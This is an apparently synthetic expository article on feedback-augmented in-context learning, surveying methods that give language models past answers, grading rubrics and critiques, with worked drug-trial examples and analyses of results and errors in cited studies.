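# Feedback-augmented in-context learning: giving language models past grading criteria and critiques alongside examples

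## What feedback-augmented in-context learning is

Feedback-augmented in-context learning is a way of prompting a large language model with past questions, a model's answers to them, and information about how a grader marked those answers. This information includes one or more of the grading criteria, the score, and a written critique. The prompt ends with a new question, and the aim is to get a better answer to it than the model would give with no examples, or with only examples of good answers.

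A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its prompt, which is the text it receives, and on its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training and normally stay fixed afterwards. In-context learning is a model's use of material in its prompt to do a task better, with no change to its weights. The most common form is few-shot prompting, which became widely known in 2020 through the work of Brown and colleagues on OpenAI's model GPT-3. A few-shot prompt lists correct examples, each containing only an input and a right or high-quality output. A new input follows, and the model continues the pattern by supplying the missing output.

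Correct examples show the model the right answers but not the mistakes it tends to make. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving In-Context Learning with Prediction Feedback for Sentiment Analysis*, found that a model prompted with only texts and their correct labels still labeled neutral sentences as positive or negative, and joy as optimism. They therefore added the model's own earlier predictions to the examples, each marked with a line of feedback on whether it was right.

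### A graded answer

An invented example will introduce the vocabulary. A model reads the summary of a trial in which 1,000 patients took a heart drug and 1,000 took a placebo. Within a year, 40 patients in the drug group and 60 in the placebo group had a heart attack. Asked whether the trial shows that the drug works, the model says yes, because patients on the drug had a third fewer heart attacks than those on the placebo.

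The grader scores answers against a list of criteria, or rubric, with 2 points for naming the comparison group, 2 for giving the absolute effect and 1 for stating the uncertainty. The absolute effect is the difference between the two risks, here 6% minus 4%, or 2 percentage points. The relative risk is their ratio, which would be the same if the drug had lowered the risk from 0.06% to 0.04%, so the rubric gives points for the difference instead. The model's answer scores 2 out of 5, for mentioning the placebo group. The grader also writes a critique, which explains what is wrong or missing in this answer. Here, the critique is that the answer gave only the relative risk. A reference answer, one that the grader knows to be correct, would state that the risk was 2 percentage points lower on the drug than on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.9 points, and that the trial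 therefore gives some evidence of a benefit.

Real criteria are usually longer. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, graded writing tasks on three to seven weighted dimensions, most with descriptions of four or five performance levels. The grader was a judge, meaning a language model that grades answers, and judges make errors.

Some graders return only a pass or fail. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) gives examples of three kinds of feedback and calls them all critiques: a sentence stating that the solution is incorrect, the same sentence with the correct answer (7/25) added, and a step-by-step evaluation of the reasoning. The word is more useful if it covers only the third kind, because the first two don't explain how the solution went wrong.

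### The feedback record

The whole heart-drug episode fits into one feedback record,

(q, a, R, s, c, a*),

where q is the question, a the earlier answer, R the criteria, s the score or verdict, c the critique and a* the reference answer. Few prompts hold all six fields, and the omissions matter. With s alone, a model cannot tell which points the answer lost: an answer that gave the absolute effect and forgot the placebo group would also have scored 2. The critique identifies the missing absolute effect but leaves out the missing uncertainty, so a prompt with c and without R gives no sign that the fifth point exists. The reference answer contains everything that earns points, mixed with wording that earns none.

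Grading can also use a field that the model never sees. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of professional assignments for agents, which are language models that use tools and software. Experts wrote 16,125 criteria for it, but an agent that fails an assignment is told only the broad category in which it fell short. The individual criteria and the reference answers stay hidden. Two experiments with equally detailed rubrics can therefore give the model very different information.

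### From few-shot prompting to stored critiques

Few-shot prompting keeps q and a* and drops the rest. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) was an early departure from this, pairing GPT-3 with a growing store of user corrections. In the paper's example, a user asks for a word similar to "good", and GPT-3 answers "wood", treating the request as one about sound. The user explains that "similar to" refers to meaning. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the closest stored question and adds the explanation saved with it to the prompt. The experiments used simulated users.

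Two methods from March 2023 made written feedback a standard tool. In *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), one model writes an answer, criticises it, and rewrites it with the criticism in the prompt, for up to four rounds. Across seven kinds of task, the rewritten outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than one-step answers. Mathematics was the exception, with gains of 0.2 points or less. The model struggled to find its own errors there, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

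In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model receives less detailed feedback, often just whether it succeeded or failed. It uses that feedback and the record of its attempt to write a short reflection on what went wrong, then reads the reflection before trying the same task again. The prompt keeps only the last one to three reflections. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over repeated trials.

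Later work varied which fields the examples include. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) compared examples with only correct answers, examples that add a wrong answer, and examples that also explain the error. Adding mistakes often helped but could also hurt, as it did for the model Command R on grade-school arithmetic. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong answers from small models and used critiques of those answers to guide larger models of the same family, so the "earlier answer" in a record can come from a different model than the one later given the record.

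| Method | What it keeps from the record | Where it uses the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | q, a* | New question |
| *MemPrompt*, Madaan and colleagues | c, with q serving only to look it up | New, similar question |
| *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues | q, a, c, and on some tasks s | Same question |
| *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues | q and a reflection written from a and s | Same question |
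| Prediction feedback, Xu and colleagues | q, a, a* and a verdict in words | New question |
| Explicit mistakes, Alazraki and colleagues | q, a, c, a* | New question |
| *CritICL*, Wu and colleagues | q, a, c and a label for the type of error | New question |
| Memory files, Gallego | General notes written from a and c; R stays private | New task |

The technique has no settled name. Xu and colleagues call theirs in-context learning with prediction feedback. *Enhancing In-Context Learning with Answer Feedback for Multi-Span Question Answering* (2023) describes a closely related method, which compares a model's predictions on the example questions with the labelled answers. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) places retrieved corrections before a user's next query. In the experiments in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026),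 a teacher comments on a single problem over several turns, although the title suggests the same procedure. Names therefore don't reliably show whether feedback is used to improve the answer to the original question or to answer a new one.

### Revision and transfer

In revision, the model uses feedback to redo the same task. It receives q, its answer a and feedback on a, and produces a second answer to q. In transfer, the model uses feedback from earlier tasks on a new one. It receives one or more records and a question q′ that none of them contains.

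The two gains need different comparisons. A revised answer should beat a fresh attempt at q without feedback, since a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure with the number it solves in K independent attempts. On a domain-reasoning benchmark, independent attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts with feedback. A transfer gain is the score on q′ with the records in the prompt minus the score on q′ without them.

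A model can show a large revision gain without a transfer gain, because feedback on an answer may contain part of the correct answer. Yen and colleagues point out that raw test output can reveal the result a program should have produced. If the critique of the heart-drug answer had included "the absolute effect is 2 percentage points", the model could have fixed that answer by copying the figure, but the critique would not have helped it with the next trial.

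*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both transfer and revision on the same coding tasks. Its system drew behavioural rules from a simulated user's feedback on 60 tasks and was tested on 49 others. The gain from transfer, measured before the user had commented on the new task, was under 2 points. The rules raised the quality score from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revision through interaction with the user during the task, without any rules from past tasks, raised the same models' scores to 57.6 and 62.8, gains of 21 and 26 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of revision, because the user also supplied information about the task that no record of other tasks could have contained.

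In a similar robotics study, *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026), the model GPT-6 Astra practised manipulation tasks and kept its files from round to round. With files refined on one fixed arrangement of objects, it succeeded in 14 of 16 tests on that arrangement and 27 of 60 on new ones. The tests were not matched, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the practice probably transferred, though, because the model succeeded in only 3 of 36 tests without any history under a related protocol.

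Gains on new inputs also don't show that a model can use feedback to correct the original mistakes. Xu and colleagues found gains on new sentences, but they never asked their model to redo an old one.

Some experiments fall between the two. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) ran an agent through the same 97 banking tasks four times, with a memory that persisted between runs. On the second run, the agent could retrieve a rule derived from its own failure at the same task, which is closer to revision than the phrase "continual learning" suggests. In *Continual Learning Exam*, one round of feedback and resubmission raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but a repaired submission also unlocks the next assignment, so the figure includes both the repair and whatever the agent achieves afterwards.

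### What carries over to the next question

Suppose the next question describes a trial in which 200 patients took a new antidepressant and 200 took an older one. In the first group 30 patients relapsed, and in the second 36 did. The model must say whether the trial shows that the new drug works better. A good answer names the older drug as the comparison, gives the absolute effect (3 percentage points fewer relapses) and adds that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points worse to 10 points better, so the trial does not show a benefit.

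All the criteria in the heart-drug record apply to the new question, provided that the grader still uses them. The critique also applies if the model treats it as a general instruction to report the difference in risk as well as the ratio. The score of 2 applies only to the old answer. The heart-attack figures, the word "placebo" and the favourable conclusion do not apply to the new question. The reference answer is a useful pattern but a dangerous source of facts, because a model that followed it too closely would declare that the antidepressant works.

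*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this kind of error in a puzzle game where the direction of a control reverses between levels. In all three runs, the model Claude Opus 5 wrongly carried the old direction into the next level. In one run, it corrected the stored value and made the same mistake at the next reversal. In the other two, it replaced the value with a blank to fill in at each level, and it worked out the new direction within a few actions. The same fix works for the drug trials. A lesson, meaning a short general rule distilled from one or more records, should leave the name of the comparison group blank and tell the model to identify the group.

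The model also has to decide whether old feedback applies. *RLVF* (2024) includes a prompt in which the model must explain in two or three sentences whether the feedback fits the new request, and use the feedback only if it does. Even when a model recognises that a rule is relevant, it may not follow it. When Zhou and colleagues placed a user's full list of past preferences in the prompts of six models, compliance with the preferences that applied rose from 31.6% to only 55.0%.

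## Choosing between correct examples and examples that include mistakes

Someone with a store of graded answers has to decide whether to show the model the mistakes. The heart-drug record could become a correct example, with only the question and the reference answer. It could also include the answer that gave only the relative risk, which would make the prompt longer. Two 2025 experiments compared these options, with opposite results. In one, seven models usually solved mathematics problems slightly better when their examples included mistakes. In the other, four smaller models labelling text mostly did no better or did worse, and in the most extreme case their scores fell far below chance.

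### Wrong solutions to mathematics problems

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *No Need for Explanations*, the published version of the study of mistakes mentioned earlier, built prompts of eight examples in three formats. In the notation of the feedback record, these were:

- correct answers only: (q, a*)
- mistakes added: (q, a, a*)
- mistakes and critiques added: (q, a, c, a*)

In one example, a box holds four bags of 20 cookies, each cookie has 20 calories, and the question is how many calories the box contains. The wrong answer correctly calculates 400 calories per bag but then divides by 4 to get 100. The critique identifies the division as the mistake and explains that the total should cover all 80 cookies. The correct answer is 1,600. A model given the wrong answer without the critique has to find the error itself.

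The mistakes came from older or smaller models (LLaMA 30B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B), never from the model under test. GPT-4 wrote the critiques. The four datasets were GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), ASDiv (more varied school problems), AQuA (algebra from postgraduate admissions tests) and PRM800K (competition mathematics). This table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved in two of these datasets.

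| Model | GSM8K, correct only | GSM8K, mistakes | GSM8K, mistakes and critiques | PRM800K, correct only | PRM800K, mistakes | PRM800K, mistakes and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 91.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 | 48.4 | 48.1 |
| Command R | 63.1 | 60.5 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Command R Refresh | 78.9 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 | 79.9 | 76.0 | 23.9 | 21.1 | 18.1 |
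| Command R+ Refresh | 75.6 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 31.9 | 29.7 | 26.8 |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| WizardLM | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 60.8 |

Adding mistakes without critiques beat correct answers alone in 22 of the 28 pairings of a model with one of the four datasets. The average gain across all 28 pairings was 1.6 percentage points, and the median was just over 1 point. Command R+ and its refreshed version each improved by more than 10 points on GSM8K, and those two results account for almost half of the total gain. Command R did worse on three of the four datasets, including a drop of about 7 points on ASDiv, and both versions of Command R+ did worse on the competition problems.

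Adding critiques eliminated the average benefit. Prompts with both mistakes and critiques beat correct answers alone in only 15 of the 28 pairings and scored 0.3 points lower on average.

These small averages also depend on very few examples. The team took the first eight usable wrong answers for each dataset and used them throughout. It repeated each test five times, but that only measures how much a model's output varies when the prompt stays the same. Eight different examples might have raised or lowered the scores by more than a point or two. The consistency across models is reassuring, but all seven were given the same examples.

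The experiment also had models correct wrong solutions to new problems. On this task, examples with mistakes raised accuracy by 4.4 points over correct answers alone. Command R, which got worse at solving GSM8K problems, rose from 17.2% to 31.1% at correcting wrong solutions to them. In this experiment, seeing mistakes helped more with correcting solutions, which is close to revision, than with solving new problems, which is transfer and is what matters for most uses of stored feedback.

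Adding mistakes also makes a prompt longer, and the extra length alone might help. Alazraki and colleagues therefore compared the eight examples with mistakes against fourteen correct examples, which take up about the same space. Averaged over the models, the examples with mistakes did better on every dataset and group of tasks except one, where they tied, and the gap was often 3 points or more. This is the paper's best argument for showing mistakes, since a prompt writer would otherwise fill that space with more correct examples.

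A smaller, preliminary test on Command R+ was less favourable to including mistakes. The model solved 76.9% of GSM8K problems when each example question came with two correct solutions, and 81.1% when it came with a wrong and a correct one. In the main experiment it had solved 69.7% with a single correct solution. The instructions differed slightly between the two tests, but the figures suggest that more than half of this model's unusually large gain came from seeing a second solution, whether right or wrong.

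### Why the critiques did not help

Surprisingly, adding accurate critiques of the mistakes made prompts worse. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the critiques too closely. To test this, they asked models to write critiques of new wrong answers. Models that had seen critiques reused more two-word phrases from them, with an average similarity score of 0.152, compared with 0.093 for models that had seen only the mistakes and corrections. Their critiques were also longer, averaging 373 characters instead of 237.

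The longer critiques were hardly any better. Four annotators rated 300 of them, 100 from each prompt format, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average was 1.01 for models that had seen critiques, 0.98 for models that had seen mistakes without critiques, and 0.68 for models that had seen only correct answers. Seeing a wrong answer next to a right one therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn what a critique should contain. However, the ratings don't show that imitation caused the lower scores on new problems. Testing shorter or reworded critiques would have checked this more directly.

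Another possible cause is the quality of the critiques. The team checked them, but at least two of the eight for GSM8K contain errors. One places a miscount in the second line of an answer when it is in the third. Another concerns a problem in which Boris divides 92 sweets equally among four bowls and then removes 3 from each. According to the critique, the answer should subtract after dividing, and should subtract 12 rather than 3. Either change alone gives the right answer of 20 per bowl (92/4 − 3 or (92 − 12)/4), but a model that made both would get 92/4 − 12 = 11. Two flawed critiques probably can't explain results on four datasets, but they make it harder to conclude that good critiques are useless.

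### Wrong labels in text classification

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, expected models to benefit from seeing their own errors next to the right answers. They tested this on 17 text-classification datasets, in which a model picks a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a product review. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-J 6B. (The numbers give their size in billions of parameters, or weights.) The procedure had five steps:

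1. Choose eight texts with known labels.
2. Show them to the model as ordinary correct examples and ask it to label a new text. The result is its first guess.
3. Ask the model to label each of the eight texts, using the other seven as examples.
4. Write a new prompt that gives each of the eight texts with the model's predicted label and the correct label.
5. Add the new text together with the model's first guess, and ask for the correct label.

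In the paper's illustration, the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. The new text is "What are the stars made of?", the first guess is "description" and the correct label is "entity". One of the examples above it is a question about the name of the tallest mountain, with the predicted label "entity" and the correct label "location". Another is about how many eyes a bat has, and its predicted and correct labels are both "numeric". The prompt contains no instructions or critiques.

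The researchers varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. They compared each corrective prompt with an ordinary one that paired the same eight texts with only their correct labels. The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The averages below are for two of the models across the 17 datasets, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

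| Wrong predictions shown | Llama 3.1, ordinary | Llama 3.1, corrective | Qwen2.5, ordinary | Qwen2.5, corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| 2 of 8 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 of 8 | 64.7 | 61.5 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| 6 of 8 | 63.1 | 46.5 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 63.3 | 21.4 | 67.4 | 22.1 |

Across the four models, the corrective prompts did significantly worse once two of the eight predictions were wrong (p = 0.004), but the average loss was small, at about 0.7 points. With four wrong predictions, Qwen2.5 lost almost nothing on average and did better than with ordinary prompts on 11 of the 17 datasets. The severe losses came with six and eight wrong predictions.

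In the columns for ordinary prompts, which show only correct labels, the hard texts that the model had mislabelled (lower rows) were no more useful as examples than easy ones. Llama's average was slightly lower with eight hard texts than with eight easy ones, and over all four models the differences were not significant at the paper's 1% threshold. Mistakes can still guide the choice of correct examples in other ways. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) describes a method that uses wrong examples as starting points in a search for additional correct ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did not test such a search.

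### Why the results differ

Both experiments used examples with the same structure, (q, a, a*), so the structure can't explain the disagreement. The experiments differed in several other ways, and neither varied them one at a time, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The kind of task might explain why the results differ, but the evidence is mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that corrections may work better when a task has several steps. A wrong solution to the cookie problem shows where the reasoning went wrong, whereas a label changed from "entity" to "location" comes with no reason. But mistakes also helped with some labelling tasks. Alazraki and colleagues' models improved by 5.6 points on average at labelling solutions as right or wrong, although they had to write out their reasons before choosing a label. The gains Xu and colleagues found were in sentiment labelling,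 which needs no written steps.

The source of the mistakes also differed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed each model its own errors, which it might be more likely to repeat than a weaker model's errors. But Xu and colleagues also showed their model its own errors, and it improved. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* instead has the model make mistakes on the example questions, write general principles from them, and then read those principles alongside the original correct examples.

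Mistakes can also mislead a model when they are not its own, or even plausible. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven small models multiple-choice science questions after inserting randomly chosen wrong answers to the same questions into the conversation, without correcting them. After ten repetitions, between 75% and 99% of each model's wrong answers matched the inserted one, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance among three wrong options.

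The first guess attached to the new text is a more convincing explanation. It turns the task into deciding whether to keep or replace a label. The examples contain a pattern for that decision, which is to keep the guess if all eight predictions are right and replace it if all eight are wrong.

A little algebra shows how much damage this could do. Let p be the probability that the first guess is right, k the probability that the model keeps a right guess, and r the probability that it replaces a wrong guess with the right label. The final accuracy is then

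pk + (1 − p)r.

A model that always copies its first guess has k = 1 and r = 0, which gives an accuracy of p. With only two labels, a model that always switches has k = 0 and r = 1, which gives an accuracy of 1 − p. If its first guesses were right 91% of the time, its final answers would be right 9% of the time.

The scores at both extremes fit this account. When all the shown predictions were right, Llama and Mistral scored the same as with ordinary prompts on every one of the 17 datasets, to one decimal place, as they would if they had copied each first guess. When all were wrong, the results on a balanced two-label dataset of customer reviews were close to what constant switching would produce. (With balanced labels, macro-F1 is roughly equal to accuracy.)

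| Model | Ordinary prompt | Expected if it switched every label | Corrective prompt, 8 of 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 91.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Mistral | 91.4 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 84.3 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-J | 86.2 | 13.8 | 11.9 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the losses to confusion, but a confused model choosing at random between two labels would score about 50. To score near 10, a model has to identify the right label in most cases and choose the other one. These models seem to have learned the wrong rule very well from their examples.

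A mixture of right and wrong predictions gives the model a chance to learn a better rule, and sometimes it apparently did. On DBpedia, a dataset with 14 topic labels, Llama's score rose from 81.6 to 86.6 with six of eight predictions wrong, and Qwen2.5's rose from 74.1 to 81.4 with four wrong. Switching every label could not have produced these scores, because most of the first guesses were already right. The models must have kept most of those and corrected some of the others. It is unclear why this happened on DBpedia, but with 14 labels, the examples may have revealed particular mix-ups between topics instead of a simple swap. GPT-J's score fell from 73.8 to 59.0 with six wrong predictions.

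The same formula helps explain the mathematics results. A model solving a new problem received no first guess, so it had nothing to switch. In the repair task it did receive an earlier answer, but the researchers supplied only wrong ones and told the model so. In that case p = 0, and replacing every answer does no harm. A simple test of this explanation would be to remove the first guess from the corrective prompt and keep the eight examples unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did not report such a test.

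This matters for anyone who stores mainly failures. A model that is right 90% of the time would mislabel, on average, fewer than one of eight randomly chosen texts, so a prompt is full of its mistakes only if someone deliberately selected them. Suppose a prompt contains eight failures like the heart-drug answer, followed by the model's draft about the antidepressant trial and a request to correct it. The model may change the draft even if it is already right. Leaving out the draft avoids this problem. If the draft is needed, some examples should show a good answer that needed no change.

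### Newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021, and the other models in the two experiments date from 2023 or 2024. None was trained to work through a problem at length before answering, as reasoning models are. Using a larger model may not be enough to fix the labelling results, because a preliminary test with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave similar results. There appears to be no direct replication of either experiment on current models. In the closest later test, which also used models from 2024, Wu and colleagues found that critiqued mistakes worked better than five correct examples when the mistakes were chosen to match a model's likely errors, but worse when they were chosen at random.

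More recent models are still sensitive to wrong answers in their prompts. Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 spatial reasoning problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when a wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply. These answers weren't marked as wrong and concerned the same problem the model had to solve, so the result doesn't count against showing corrected mistakes on other questions. But it suggests that old wrong answers should be clearly labeled and corrected, particularly if the new question resembles the old one.

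*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that even correct worked solutions can lower the performance of newer reasoning models. When an example and a new question share much of their wording, the model often treats them as equivalent and copies intermediate steps, or even the conclusion. Whichever does better in a comparison, correct examples or examples with mistakes, could therefore still do worse than no examples at all. A fair test on a current model needs to include a prompt with no examples and try several different sets of each type of example.

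## Adding critiques and selecting which past mistakes to show

The critiques that Alazraki and colleagues tested added little, but the team had not selected the mistakes to suit the model or the question. With thousands of graded answers stored, a system can choose more deliberately. One option is to distil the mistakes into general lessons and show only those. Another, used in Wu and colleagues' CritICL, is to sort the mistakes by type and show a few of the types that the model is most likely to repeat. A model shown five critiqued mistakes this way scored slightly higher than it did by majority vote over five separate answers, and with less compute. However, some of the baselines are so low that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

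### General lessons from induced mistakes

*In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* introduced a method called LEAP in 2024. It starts from the correct examples that an ordinary few-shot prompt would contain, usually three, and makes the model fail on them:

1. The model answers each example question 15 times without seeing any examples, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The wrong answers become the mistakes.
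2. For each mistake, the model compares its own reasoning with the correct reasoning, explains what went wrong and writes a principle for avoiding it. The instructions ask for a general principle instead of a comment on that one question.
3. The model condenses these "low-level" principles into about five "high-level" ones.
4. Every new question then gets a prompt with one of the two sets of principles and the original correct examples.

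The final prompt contains the principles and the (q, a*) pairs, but none of the wrong answers. In the paper's example, a model calculates the logarithm of 9 to the base 1/3 as 2, when it is −2. The resulting principle is to work out the powers of the base carefully. With it, the model solves another logarithm problem that it had previously got wrong. Preparing the principles takes only about 34 calls to the model.

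LEAP's best results were with GPT-4, whose score rose from 72.1% to 79.6% on DROP, a test of numerical reasoning about passages of text, and from 36.4% to 39.7% on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 3.5 points on HotpotQA with the low-level principles but hardly changed on DROP. Gemini Pro gained about 3 points on DROP and lost between 3 and 5 on HotpotQA, apparently because its principles for HotpotQA followed the examples too closely. Over all 16 pairings of a model with one of the four main datasets, the average gain was 0.7 points for low-level principles and 0.6 for high-level ones. The average gain was close to zero on the eight pairings that involved mathematics.

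The paper also reports that at least one of LEAP's two versions beat ordinary prompting in 37 of 42 comparisons on a set of harder reasoning tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even if all three prompts were equally good, at least one version would come out ahead about two times in three, or in 28 of the 42. The team also picked these tasks because they showed the most meaningful differences.

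LEAP gives every question the same principles and derives them from very few examples. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes*, tried to fix both problems. GPT-4 Turbo compared a weaker model's mistakes on training questions with the correct answers, then wrote a reason and advice for each mistake. The system grouped the mistakes by reason. Each new prompt contained principles for the whole task, plus advice from the most similar questions in each group. Adding these principles and advice to worked examples raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 61.1% to 63.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 63.1% to 65.0% for Qwen-Turbo. Accuracy on a logic benchmark did not rise steadily as the collection of mistakes grew from 500 to 3,000 entries.

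### Building a bank of critiqued mistakes

CritICL shows the mistakes themselves. Wu and colleagues first build a bank of them, which they can reuse for any number of new questions:

1. Three small models from one family answer about 15,000 training questions, five times each. The questions come from GSM8K and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. For the Qwen2.5 family, the small models have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.
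2. The system compares the answers (up to 225,000 of them) with the known ones and keeps those that are wrong.
3. GPT-4o-mini gives each wrong answer up to five labels for the type of error, such as "overcounting in combinatorics" or "logical step skipping". A clustering step merges labels with similar meanings.
4. GPT-4o-mini also writes a short critique that identifies the main mistake, explains it and describes how to fix it. It does not see the reference answer, and its instructions tell it not to write out the full solution.

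Each example in the final prompt is therefore (q, a, c). Alazraki and colleagues always included the correct answer as well, whereas CritICL shows the model five wrong solutions and no correct ones.

The method relies on large models making the same kinds of mistakes as smaller models in the same family. When Wu and colleagues ranked the error types by frequency, the combined ranking for the three small Qwen models closely matched that of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order). The small Llama models' ranking had a correlation of only 0.46 with that of the large Qwen model. Both families answered the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain the closer match among the Qwen models.

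### Choosing five mistakes

Both versions of CritICL start by choosing a set of error types to target. The static version uses the most common types among the family's small models. The dynamic version asks the large model to predict up to five types of error it might make on the new question.

The selection rule gives each stored mistake one point for every label it shares with the target set and sorts the mistakes by score. It then goes down the list, picking only mistakes that cover a target type no earlier pick covered. If it reaches the end with fewer than five, it fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring mistakes it skipped.

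Suppose the target set for questions about drug trials is "relative effect only", "no uncertainty" and "no comparison group", and the prompt has room for two mistakes. The heart-drug answer and a second answer both have the first two labels, so each scores 2. A third answer has only the label "no comparison group" and scores 1. The rule picks the heart-drug answer, skips the second because it adds no new label, and picks the third. If the prompt had room for three, the rule would then add the second.

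The score does not depend on the question's topic. In the paper's example, a model must subtract the smallest of 3/7, 4/3, 11/8 and 6/16 from the largest. It takes 4/3 to be the largest and answers 23/24 instead of 1. A search by topic would return other fraction problems. CritICL instead finds a geometry problem in which a model misjudged which region was largest, because the error is similar.

In the static version, the selection rule does not depend on the new question. Unless it breaks ties at random, it selects the same five mistakes for every question and uses the rest of the bank only to identify them.

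### Accuracy and cost

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B. The tests included GSM8K, MATH and three American school competitions: AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The overall score is the average of two averages, one for GSM8K and MATH and one for the competitions. The last column gives the average number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per MATH question.

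| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Competitions | Overall | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 88.5 | 63.2 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 623 |
| Five fixed correct examples | 93.8 | 80.5 | 25.3 | 56.3 | 3,788 |
| Majority vote, five answers | 95.0 | 83.2 | 28.9 | 59.0 | 5,059 |
| Majority vote, seven answers | 94.0 | 81.0 | 26.5 | 57.0 | 5,689 |
| Self-reflection | 94.6 | 82.5 | 27.7 | 58.2 | 7,891 |
| CritICL, dynamic | 95.1 | 83.3 | 28.7 | 58.7 | 4,065 |
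| CritICL, static | 95.4 | 84.0 | 28.8 | 59.2 | 3,928 |

Static CritICL scored about 3 points higher than prompting with five correct examples and used only 4% more tokens. It was about as accurate as the best majority vote, so its main advantage over voting is that it used 22% fewer tokens. Self-reflection, in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, used twice as many tokens and did slightly worse.

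The saving could be larger than these figures indicate. The count for five votes includes about 3,500 input tokens, roughly one prompt, although the model answered five times. That is reasonable if the system can process the shared prompt once and reuse the result. If it has to process the prompt again for every answer, voting uses about 19,000 tokens per question. However, the figures leave out the tokens used to build the bank, which Wu and colleagues do not report.

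The dynamic version, which predicts the errors for each question, scored below the static one overall on all three large models tested, and it needs an extra call to the model. Perhaps models are poor at predicting their own mistakes, but the paper does not compare the predictions with the errors the models went on to make. In Sun and colleagues' system, by contrast, removing the advice chosen for each question hurt performance more than removing the general principles.

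### Errors in the averages and low baselines

The overall column for the smaller Qwen2.5-32B contains mistakes. The entries for prompts with no examples or with correct examples equal the mean of their two averages, apart from rounding, but all seven entries for the other methods are 0.5 to 0.95 points higher than the mean of theirs.

| Method, Qwen2.5-32B | Overall, as printed | Overall, recomputed |
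|---|---|---|
| Five fixed correct examples | 46.0 | 46.00 |
| Majority vote, three answers | 47.9 | 47.15 |
| Majority vote, five answers | 48.9 | 48.20 |
| Majority vote, seven answers | 49.5 | 48.70 |
| Self-reflection | 48.4 | 47.80 |
| Judge picks from five answers | 49.0 | 48.50 |
| CritICL, dynamic | 49.1 | 48.45 |
| CritICL, static | 49.8 | 48.85 |

Static CritICL still scores highest, but its lead over five correct examples shrinks from 3.8 points to 2.9, and its lead over the best vote shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15. In the table for the 72B model, only the dynamic entry is clearly wrong. It should be 58.95, the same as the best vote.

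The baselines are a more serious problem. Qwen, the developer of the Qwen2.5 models, has published scores for them and for Llama 3.1 70B, the third large model in the CritICL tests. They are far higher than the scores Wu and colleagues obtained without examples. These are the results on MATH:

| Model | No examples | Five correct examples | CritICL, static | Published by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
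| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.1 | 55.3 | 59.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.2 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.2 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 |

CritICL roughly restores the published score for the two largest models but leaves Qwen2.5-32B 24 points short. Qwen lists 65.9 for its 3B model, so on these figures the 32B model with CritICL did worse than one of the small models whose mistakes were supposed to help it. Qwen may have tested under different conditions, but that is unlikely to explain the 41-point gap between 42.1 and 83.1.

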